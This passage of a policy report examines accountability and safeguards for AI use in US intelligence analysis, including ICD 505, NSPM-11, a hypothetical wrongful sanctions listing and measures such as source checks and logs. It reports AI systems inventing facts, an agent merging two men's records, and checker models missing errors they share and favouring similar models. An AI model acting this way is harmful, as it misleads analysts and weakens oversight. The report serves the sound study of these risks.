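NSPM-11 also rescinded NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum, "and associated guidance". ICD 505 requires a common framework for managing AI risk that includes the restrictions and minimum practices in NSM-25 and its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The directive therefore still relies on rules that the president has withdrawn. One of them barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. ICD 505 has a similar notice rule of its own, but with wider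 exceptions.

ICD 505 is probably still in force, though "associated guidance" could be read to include it because ODNI wrote it partly to carry out NSM-25. ICD 505 also rests on statutes, and NSPM-11 orders agencies to update their policies, which would make little sense if it had already cancelled them. The rules on personnel, notice, audits and wrong outputs do not depend on NSM-25.

ODNI does not appear to have revised ICD 505 since the repeal. It made technical amendments to reflect orders that ended federal diversity programmes, but the amended text still relies on NSM-25. The Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives shows no version later than January 2025. In July 2026 the agencies' guidance page, which carries the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed the repealed framework. A federal statute requires the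 director of national intelligence to keep AI rules up to date, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*.

One replacement, a governance policy for AI in national security systems, was due by 3 September. Another, a set of standard testing methods, was due by 3 October. Neither had appeared publicly by early December. The testing methods may exist unpublished, because NSPM-11 required officials to submit them for review but to publish them only "where appropriate". The White House budget office (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems are jointly responsible for the governance policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* describes that committee's role in cybersecurity, which is a separate issue from the accuracy of an assessment.

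Opinions of NSPM-11 depend largely on what people expect to follow it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights, whereas the old framework banned some uses and set minimum practices for risky ones. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum as part of a turn towards caution by an administration that had placed relatively few restrictions on AI companies.

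Two former officials take a middle position in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He approves of holding leaders who already have authority accountable, but warns that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-led the aircraft experiment described earlier, sees more continuity with NSM-25 than change, but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to apply the policy. Both want Congress involved, and Nguyen would write the main elements into law. While the governance policy remains unpublished, EPIC's complaint accurately describes the public rules, though agencies may act differently in private.

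### Rules for civilian agencies and allies

American civilian agencies follow OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and let people intervene. An agency must stop using a system that falls short if it cannot reduce the risk. The table draws on ICD 505 and Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

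| | Intelligence agencies (ICD 505) | Civilian agencies (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns that AI was involved | Recipients of the data, with exceptions | The public, through a yearly inventory of uses |
| Waivers from minimum practices | Reported to the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer within three days | Published with a justification |
| Remedy for a person harmed | None | An appeal or other remedy, for high-impact AI |

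The words "a principal basis" leave civilian agencies some room for interpretation. If an official rewrites a model's findings in her own memo, the agency can argue that the memo was the basis for the decision. Under NSPM-11, the missing national security policy should match M-25-21 as far as appropriate, so some of the civilian protections may eventually apply to intelligence work.

Allied governments mostly exempt intelligence from their general AI rules. Australia's policy requires each agency to name officials accountable for AI, but does not cover the defence portfolio or the national intelligence agencies. Canada's directive on automated decisions excludes national security systems, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

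Britain has no published equivalent of ICD 505 for its assessment bodies. Departments publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, with exemptions for national security. The Data Protection Act 2018 generally bars the intelligence services from using automation alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone. It also lets people ask for the reasoning behind the processing of their data. Ministers can set aside both protections for national security, and the bar on automated decisions does not help if an analyst approved the model's answer, however quickly.

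### A wrong sanctions listing

In January 2021, before these tools were in use, the US Treasury sanctioned an Italian, Alessandro Bazzoni, for helping Venezuela sell oil. It also listed businesses belonging to other men with the same name, including a restaurant owner in Verona. It took those businesses off the list about ten weeks later.

An agent could cause the same mistake. Suppose the Treasury's intelligence office uses one to look for a financier of arms shipments. The agent finds a company director who has the same name but is a different man, and adds his passport number to the financier's record. The analyst opens the company register page, which is genuine, and accepts the match. Her reviewer checks the endnotes and the probability terms. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, relies on the assessment, and a senior official signs the listing. The director loses access to his accounts,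 and under the 50 Percent Rule so does any company he owns half or more of.

| Who or what | Part in the error | Duty | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Joined two men's records | None in law | The agency can correct or withdraw it |
| Analyst | Accepted the match | Responsible for the analysis under ICD 505 | Her managers |
| Reviewer | Checked the wording but not the identity | To apply ICD 203 | The reviewer's managers |
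| Official who signs | Relied on the assessment | To have enough evidence for the listing | A court can overturn the decision |
| Agency head | Approved a tool that nobody had tested on shared names | To test and audit it under ICD 505 | Inspectors general and Congress |
| Vendor | Supplied the model | Whatever its contract requires | The agency can withhold payment or end the contract |

The intelligence office is part of the intelligence community and comes under ICD 505, but OFAC, which makes the listing, does not. The notice that a model influenced the assessment is meant for the assessment's recipients, and ICD 505 does not require OFAC to pass that notice on to the man it lists.

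The vendor is the least likely to be held accountable. Under NSPM-11, contracts must prevent companies from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval, a requirement that arose from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's four pillars will become contract requirements. One pillar, assurance, calls for reliable systems, so future contracts might set a maximum error rate. Without such a term, a single wrong match would rarely breach the contract.

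### What the listed person can challenge

The director's best chance is to petition OFAC with evidence of mistaken identity. He does not need to know how the error arose, and OFAC can remove him from its sanctions list without a court order.

If OFAC refuses, he can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support in the record. Judges defer heavily to the government on national security. They ask whether the evidence could reasonably support the listing, even if they might have decided differently. A foreigner without substantial ties to the United States generally cannot claim a constitutional right to due process.

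Such cases are hard but possible to win. In March 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a company linked to China's military. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award to its founder, and the judge found this evidence insufficient. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list two months later. That list worked differently from OFAC's, but the case shows that a court can reject conclusions drawn from public sources.

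In such a case the agency has to produce the administrative record, which is the material the decision-maker considered directly or indirectly. The register page and the assessment would normally belong in it. It is less clear whether the agent's log does, and no court appears to have settled the question. The government could argue that the log is part of its internal deliberations, which American courts usually let agencies withhold. The director's lawyer could reply that the log is evidence, because it contains the step that attached the director's passport number to another man's name.

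His case may fail before that argument starts, because the law allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone. His lawyer may see only a summary. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC had violated an Oregon charity's rights by not giving it adequate reasons for its listing and not doing enough to offset the secrecy. The court still upheld the listing because it concluded that better notice would not have changed the result. The director may also never learn that a model was involved, and so not know to ask for the log. He cannot sue for a breach of NSPM-11, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

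British law has similar limits. A minister can sanction a person with only reasonable grounds to suspect that he meets the criteria. The person can ask the minister to revoke the listing and then apply to the High Court. If the evidence is secret, a security-cleared special advocate can challenge it on his behalf but generally cannot discuss it with him. Since 2022, he has been able to get damages only if the minister acted in bad faith, which would rule out compensation for honest reliance on a faulty model.

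EU courts give a listed person more help. In its 2013 *Kadi* judgment, the EU's highest court required at least one of the stated reasons to have a sufficiently solid factual basis. If the authorities withhold secret evidence from the court, it has to decide on the material it has. In the director's case, this would put pressure on the authorities to show how they connected him to the financier.

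### Who should bear the responsibility

Traditionally, the person who signs a document is responsible for it. This lets the public know whom to hold accountable, gives the signer a reason to ask hard questions before approving the document, and stops officials from blaming a machine. Horowitz considers human responsibility the right basis for governing military AI, and notes that experts from both American parties have argued for it for years.

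The anthropologist Madeleine Elish identified the main danger in this approach in 2019. She argued that a person working with an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent and so protecting the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, though years of automation had left crews with little practice for such an emergency.

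The analyst in the sanctions example is in a similar position if the agency gave her 40 matches to approve in a morning. Experiments on deference suggest that some reviewers will follow wrong advice even when nobody rushes them. She cannot properly use her right to reject a match without enough time, the original records and the model's error rate. ICD 505 does not explicitly guarantee her any of these.

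Others would hold the people who bought and deployed the system responsible, because they chose the model, decided how much to test it, and set the number of drafts each analyst must check. NSPM-11 partly supports this view, because it makes agency heads accountable, though mainly for legality. But responsibility at that level can become vague. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office (2026) says that the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and recommends that the Pentagon's chief AI office define roles in the forum meant to resolve problems with responsible AI. The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 associates it with models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

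These positions are compatible if responsibility depends on what each person could have known and prevented. The analyst should answer for the passport number because she could have checked it against the financier's date of birth in two minutes. But if tests had shown that the model often confused people with common names, and nobody warned her, most of the blame belongs to the managers who deployed it. The official who signs should answer for listing a man without asking how the agency had established his identity. In the West Midlands case, the police watchdog is investigating both a staff member and the former chief constable, so it is at least not assuming that only the person who typed the query was at fault.

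### The analytic ombuds

An analyst who thinks managers are forcing a model's conclusion on her can complain to an analytic ombuds. The 2004 law that called for analytic standards also requires the director of national intelligence to name someone to hear analysts' concerns about politicisation, biased reporting or poor tradecraft. The ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but cannot overrule the director.

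The office has sometimes criticised both sides of a dispute. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported to the Senate on intelligence about foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that analysts had used different standards for Russia and China. Some seemed reluctant to put forward their work on China because they disagreed with the administration's policies, while others complained that officials had softened or delayed work on Russia. His report came two months after the election, too late to help anyone who had relied on those assessments before the vote.

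Political pressure weakens this protection because the ombuds depends on people coming forward. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council. The council's assessment had contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. Her office presented the dismissals as part of a campaign against politicised intelligence. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching intelligence staff that only silence will protect their jobs.

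The right to reject a model's findings is weaker in that atmosphere. If a draft supports the president's claim, the analyst who rejects it has to explain herself and may face an accusation of bias. If the draft contradicts him, a manager can invoke the ban on ideological bias and ask for another model. The ombuds also works for an office whose head now has a stake in the technology. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the current director, also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026.

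Other countries give some of this work to people outside the agencies. Staff of the British intelligence services can raise concerns with an independent Staff Counsellor, and Australia's inspector-general of intelligence has examined whether agencies' assessments were free from outside influence.

All these offices were designed for human analysts, who can refuse to change a judgment and complain about being pressured. A manager who reruns a prompt until the model gives the preferred answer meets no such resistance, and there may be nobody to report it. An ombuds could still discover the reruns by reading the discarded answers, but ICD 505 does not explicitly require agencies to save them.

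## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Accountability rules mostly matter after somebody has acted on a wrong assessment, but an agency can also try to catch errors earlier. No published experiment seems to have measured how many errors any of the safeguards below removes from serving analysts' work, so the evidence comes from studies of other people or from tests on models alone.

| Safeguard | Failure it targets | Evidence so far |
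|---|---|---|
| Source check on each claim | Invented or misreported sources | Tested on models; analysts have tried a tool that cites sources, but not with and without the check |
| Analyst's judgment first | Automation bias | Tested on the public and on radiologists |
| Labels and logs | Hidden AI contributions | Required or recommended, not tested |
| Declining to answer | Confident guesses | Tested on models |
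| Several models | Random error | Tested on models; averaging has also improved human analysts' estimates |
| Bias tests at each update | Systematic bias | Tested on models |
| Deep review of a sample | Errors the other checks miss | Recommended, not tested |

### Checking each claim against its source

Software can split a draft into single claims and require each one to link to a stored passage. A second model then receives only the claim and the passage, so the rest of the draft cannot affect the result. It classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it, and the analyst reviews the claims that are not supported. This kind of check exposed the weak citations in SmartBook's summaries.

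The checkers also make mistakes. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) tested them on claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. GPT-4 and a small model built for the task both scored about 75 per cent, averaged across the two kinds of claim. The small model cost about 400 times less to run. Newer checkers are probably better, which would save analysts a lot of time. The table assumes a draft with 200 claims, six of them unsupported, and two minutes to examine each flagged claim.

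| Checker's accuracy on both kinds of claim | Unsupported claims flagged | Sound claims flagged by mistake | Analyst's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.5 of 6 | 48.5 of 194 | 106 minutes |
| 95% | 5.7 of 6 | 9.7 of 194 | 31 minutes |

A claim can pass this check and still be false, because the passage may repeat an informant's lie. The check also misses anything the draft leaves out. It cannot verify the key judgment that a coalition will probably survive, because no passage states that. The analyst has to judge whether the supported facts justify that conclusion.

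### Recording the analyst's judgment first

To limit automation bias, an agency can have the analyst write down her probability estimate and main reasons before the software shows her the model's answer. She may then change her mind, but the software keeps both versions.

Two experiments suggest that people are less likely to accept an AI system's wrong advice when they don't see it immediately, but that this has a drawback. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people answer questions about meals with help from an AI system. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the system's answer, wait for the answer, or ask for it. They relied less on wrong answers than people who were simply shown the answer with an explanation, but people disliked the most effective designs most.

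Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists, a closer match to analysts because they were experts doing their own kind of work. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

That result matters most when the model is usually right. Suppose an analyst and a model disagree about 50 claims, and the model is right about 40 of them. If writing down her own judgment first makes her reject a tenth of the model's right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones, all of which she would otherwise have accepted, she makes four new mistakes and avoids one. Judgment-first review therefore suits questions on which the model has no proven advantage, such as a foreign leader's intentions, and makes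 less sense for tasks such as comparing birth dates.

Early judgments are also useful as a record. The commercial team writing in The Cipher Brief never revises a stored judgment and uses the Brier score to compare each one with what happened. The team says this lets analysts trace a wrong forecast to the source or assumption they weighted badly, but does not claim that it makes them more accurate.

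An analyst who records her judgment first gets little protection if the agent has already chosen what she reads. She would need to look at some of the raw reporting herself before committing to an answer, which takes longer than writing down a number.

### Labels and logs

The AI notice that ICD 505 requires is more useful if it names the task the model performed. Readers who see "A model translated the intercepted call" know to watch for mistranslation, while "A model selected 40 of 900 reports" alerts them that it may have left out something important from the other 860. If every document carries the words "AI-assisted", readers will soon stop noticing them.

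A log records the prompts, the documents the agent opened, the model's version and the answers the analyst discarded. In the West Midlands case, the force took weeks to establish that Copilot had invented the football match. A log attached to the intelligence manager's email would have let someone confirm this in minutes, but only if they had suspected the claim and checked.

Storing logs is cheap, but controlling who can read them is harder. Under ODNI's directive, if a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of all that data, so a reviewer might lack clearance to read the log of a harmless question. Logs also show what a government is interested in. A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has a separate term, "government usage context", for records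 that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. If a supplier keeps such records, a foreign intelligence service would want to steal them.

A label might also make a minister distrust a correct statement, given how the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* reacted to information from an AI system. According to another article in The Cipher Brief, CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite what models contribute, and how to separate those contributions from human judgment is an open question.

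### Letting the model decline

Developers often grade models in a way that rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60 per cent confident in its answer, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which is lower than the 0 it would get for declining.

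OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, published figures for two models on short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The second model's share of right answers was only two percentage points lower, and it gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers. But more than half the answers it gave were wrong, so an analyst could not assume an answer was right just because the model gave one. Both models are now old, and neither could search.

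When evidence is poor, a model can reasonably decline to answer a factual question, such as who signed an order. But a minister who asks for a forecast needs an estimate even then, and if the model declines, someone else has to make it. An agency can ask the model for a probability and the missing fact that would change it most. The agency should also count refusals by country, since some models decline more often for one side of a dispute.

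### Asking several models

If one model makes a mistake, another may not, so averaging their answers should reduce the error. How much it helps depends on how far their errors move together. Let σ be the typical size of one model's random error and ρ the correlation between any two models' errors. Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, then dividing by n², gives the variance of the average:

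variance = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The spread, or the typical random error of the average, is the square root of the variance. The table gives the spread in percentage points, assuming a single model has a spread of 10.

| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

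At a correlation of 0.6, using ten models instead of one reduces the spread only from 10 points to 8, and three models give most of that reduction. This calculation covers only random error, and adding models does not reduce a bias they all share.

Models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60 per cent figure is a rate of matching answers, not a value of ρ, so it cannot be used directly in the formula.

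*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. When one model graded others, it gave higher scores to those whose answers resembled its own. A second company's model, used to check a draft, may therefore miss an error because it would have made the same one.

Averaging forecasts from several models can still produce good forecasts. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) combined 12 models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions, and could not distinguish the combined forecasts from those of a crowd of 925 people in accuracy. But averaging did not remove the models' shared bias towards "yes". Their average forecast was significantly above 50 per cent, although only about half the events happened.

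An analyst can also use a second model to decide which reports to check. Suppose two models each misread one report in ten, and she reads only the reports on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, both will misread about one report in 100. If the second model misreads half the reports that the first one does, both will misread five in 100. When both make the same mistake, they agree, so she won't read that report.

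Each additional model adds to the cost, because an agency has to approve, host and test it on its classified network. Before buying a fourth, the agency could measure how correlated the models' errors are on its own past questions with known answers. A market price or a human analyst's independent estimate may add more than another model, because errors in those sources are likely to have different causes from the models' errors.

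### Testing for bias at every update

A supplier's update can change a model's bias without changing its style. The country-swap test described earlier can detect this if the agency runs the same scenarios on the old and new versions. A set of 400 scenarios, each run five times in each order, requires 4,000 answers from each version. Most of the cost is the time experts spend writing the scenarios, keeping them out of training data and deciding whether a difference is justified, while computing adds little.

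Comparing two versions is less precise than testing one because both sets of results contain chance variation. In the earlier example of a seized ship, the gap between two countries, measured with 200 runs each way, had a standard error of 4.9 points. The change in that gap between versions would have a standard error of about 6.9 points (4.9 × √2), so a shift of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Halving that margin takes four times as many runs.

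Agencies also need to know when a model has changed. The GSA clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that increases bias or makes answers less truthful (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). An analyst could use the changed model for a week before her agency hears about it, and the contractor has to notice the effect before reporting it. ICD 505 lets each intelligence agency choose how often it tests and requires 30 days' notice only of expected changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. The U.S. Code also calls for guidelines on tracking which other systems are affected when an agency retrains or retires a model.

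Running the old and new versions of a model side by side for a month would give analysts time to learn how the new one behaves, at roughly twice the computing cost. An agency that suddenly loses its supplier may not have a month to do this.

### The federal demand for neutral models

The US government has tried to reduce bias through its contracts. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factually and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion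 as an example of an ideological dogma, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract requirements and left out that example. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The memo does not bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It would normally cover an unclassified chatbot such as StateChat, but not a model on the CIA's classified network. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

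Agencies have since put the principles into practice differently. The GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers chatbots and agents, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause dropped the ban on ideological judgments and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory and gave them template contract language for both principles.

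Supporters see the rules as a guard against slant, and there is a reasonable case for some rule of this kind. Models are slanted, partly because of choices that developers make and buyers cannot see. Under the memo, an agency can ask a vendor for its bias test results, the standing instructions it gives the model, and any changes it made to comply with foreign law. The agency can also ask for features that make the model cite its sources, which an analyst would probably find more useful than a promise of neutrality.

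Critics fear that the rules will lead to slanted answers. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies in 2025 to resist the order. NSPM-11, the order's principles and the memo all leave "ideological" undefined, so a company that wants to keep its contracts has a reason to avoid answers that the current government dislikes.

Companies that resell models have a more practical objection. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, told the GSA that these contractors generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The software company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control.

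The neutrality principle also misses much of the bias that matters to analysts. It forbids only bias that developers introduce intentionally, but a model can also absorb bias from a foreign state's propaganda in its training text without anyone intending it. The disclosure requirements seem the most useful part of the policy, because they give an agency information it can check. The power to test for any factor is the part most open to abuse.

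### What a test of neutrality would need

The memo's example of a bias test is a set of prompt pairs on political topics. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test of this kind, which used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions and scored how evenly each of six models helped the two sides. Scores ran from 66 per cent for Llama 4 to 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 per cent. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model to grade the responses. The test covered American politics, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model treats Russia or France.

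Officials testing models for neutrality in intelligence work would have to define beforehand whether neutral means treating all states alike or judging each by its conduct. They would also have to set the passing score before seeing any results, or they could choose one that excluded a company they disliked. People with different political views would grade a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and the published results would include how often the graders disagreed.

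The test should measure accuracy as well as equal treatment, because a model that refuses every political question treats both sides equally but isn't useful. It also needs questions whose correct answers embarrass the government that runs the test. If a model has to soften those answers to pass, the test is measuring deference to that government. An independent body could run the test instead and publish the method, while keeping some questions secret so that developers could not train models to answer them.

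### Official guidance on foundation models

An agency that finds a bias in a model may want to correct it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected material. Interim guidance from the US Intelligence Community (2024) covers the fine-tuning of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and have many uses, and which include language models. The guidance is about the privacy of Americans and sets no accuracy standard, but it affects several of the safeguards above.

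Buying a model does not generally count as collecting the personal data in its training text. But if the model's answer to a prompt contains information the agency did not already hold, and an analyst copies, saves or uses it, the agency should normally treat that information as newly collected and follow the rules approved by the attorney general. Agencies should also "explore mechanisms" to mark information about Americans so that it can be traced to the model and the activity that produced it. Tracing it would require a log, which the guidance does not require agencies to keep.

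If an agency fine-tunes a model on data covered by rules on searching, keeping and sharing, those rules apply to the model as well. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, argues that this makes no sense, because a model stores patterns in its weights and has no separate record to search for or delete. He expects cautious agencies to give up adapting models and rely on commercial ones they cannot inspect or correct. Having a model retrieve reports is less of a problem, because the reports stay in an ordinary database.

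Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which creates a privacy risk. Feldman would exempt models with verifiable protections, such as noise added during training and filters on the output. This works only if someone can verify those protections. Interagency lawyers are supposed to review the guidance every six months, but he says no revision has appeared publicly. The guidance also refers agencies to NSM-25's repealed risk framework.

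### Fitting the checks into the work

Together, these safeguards could use up the time a model saves, because they would lengthen a review process that is already slow. According to The Cipher Brief's article on analysts' experiments, a model can supply a connection in seconds, but the analyst still waits hours or days for colleagues to validate sources and approve the text.

William Schlickenmaier would redesign the process instead. In September 2026 he set out six components of what he calls software-defined intelligence. His earlier article, *Agile Analysis*, proposes a seven-step process that puts analysts and collection specialists in a team with data engineers and software developers. Such a team could build a source check into the drafting tool and fix it if it raised too many false alarms. Both articles are proposals, and testing would be needed to show whether such teams make fewer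 errors.

### Deep review of a sample

No agency has the resources to research every assessment twice, but it can do so for a random sample. Reviewers would reach their own conclusion from the raw reporting before reading the draft. This can reveal an omitted report or a badly framed question, which a claim-by-claim check would miss, and it also gives the agency an error rate.

Measuring error rates reliably requires large samples. If 2 per cent of assessments contain a serious error, a review of 50 will find none 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, reviewers need to examine 149 assessments, or 249 if they recognise only 60 per cent of the errors. If each review takes two working days, 149 reviews would take 298 days, more than one analyst's working year.

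An agency can concentrate extra reviews on assessments that could lead to sanctions or the use of force, as long as it keeps those results separate from the random sample. The planted-fault test described earlier would show how many errors the reviewers miss. The review findings will usually come too late to affect the decision that the assessment informed, but they would still let the agency correct the record and see whether its cheaper daily checks were catching errors.
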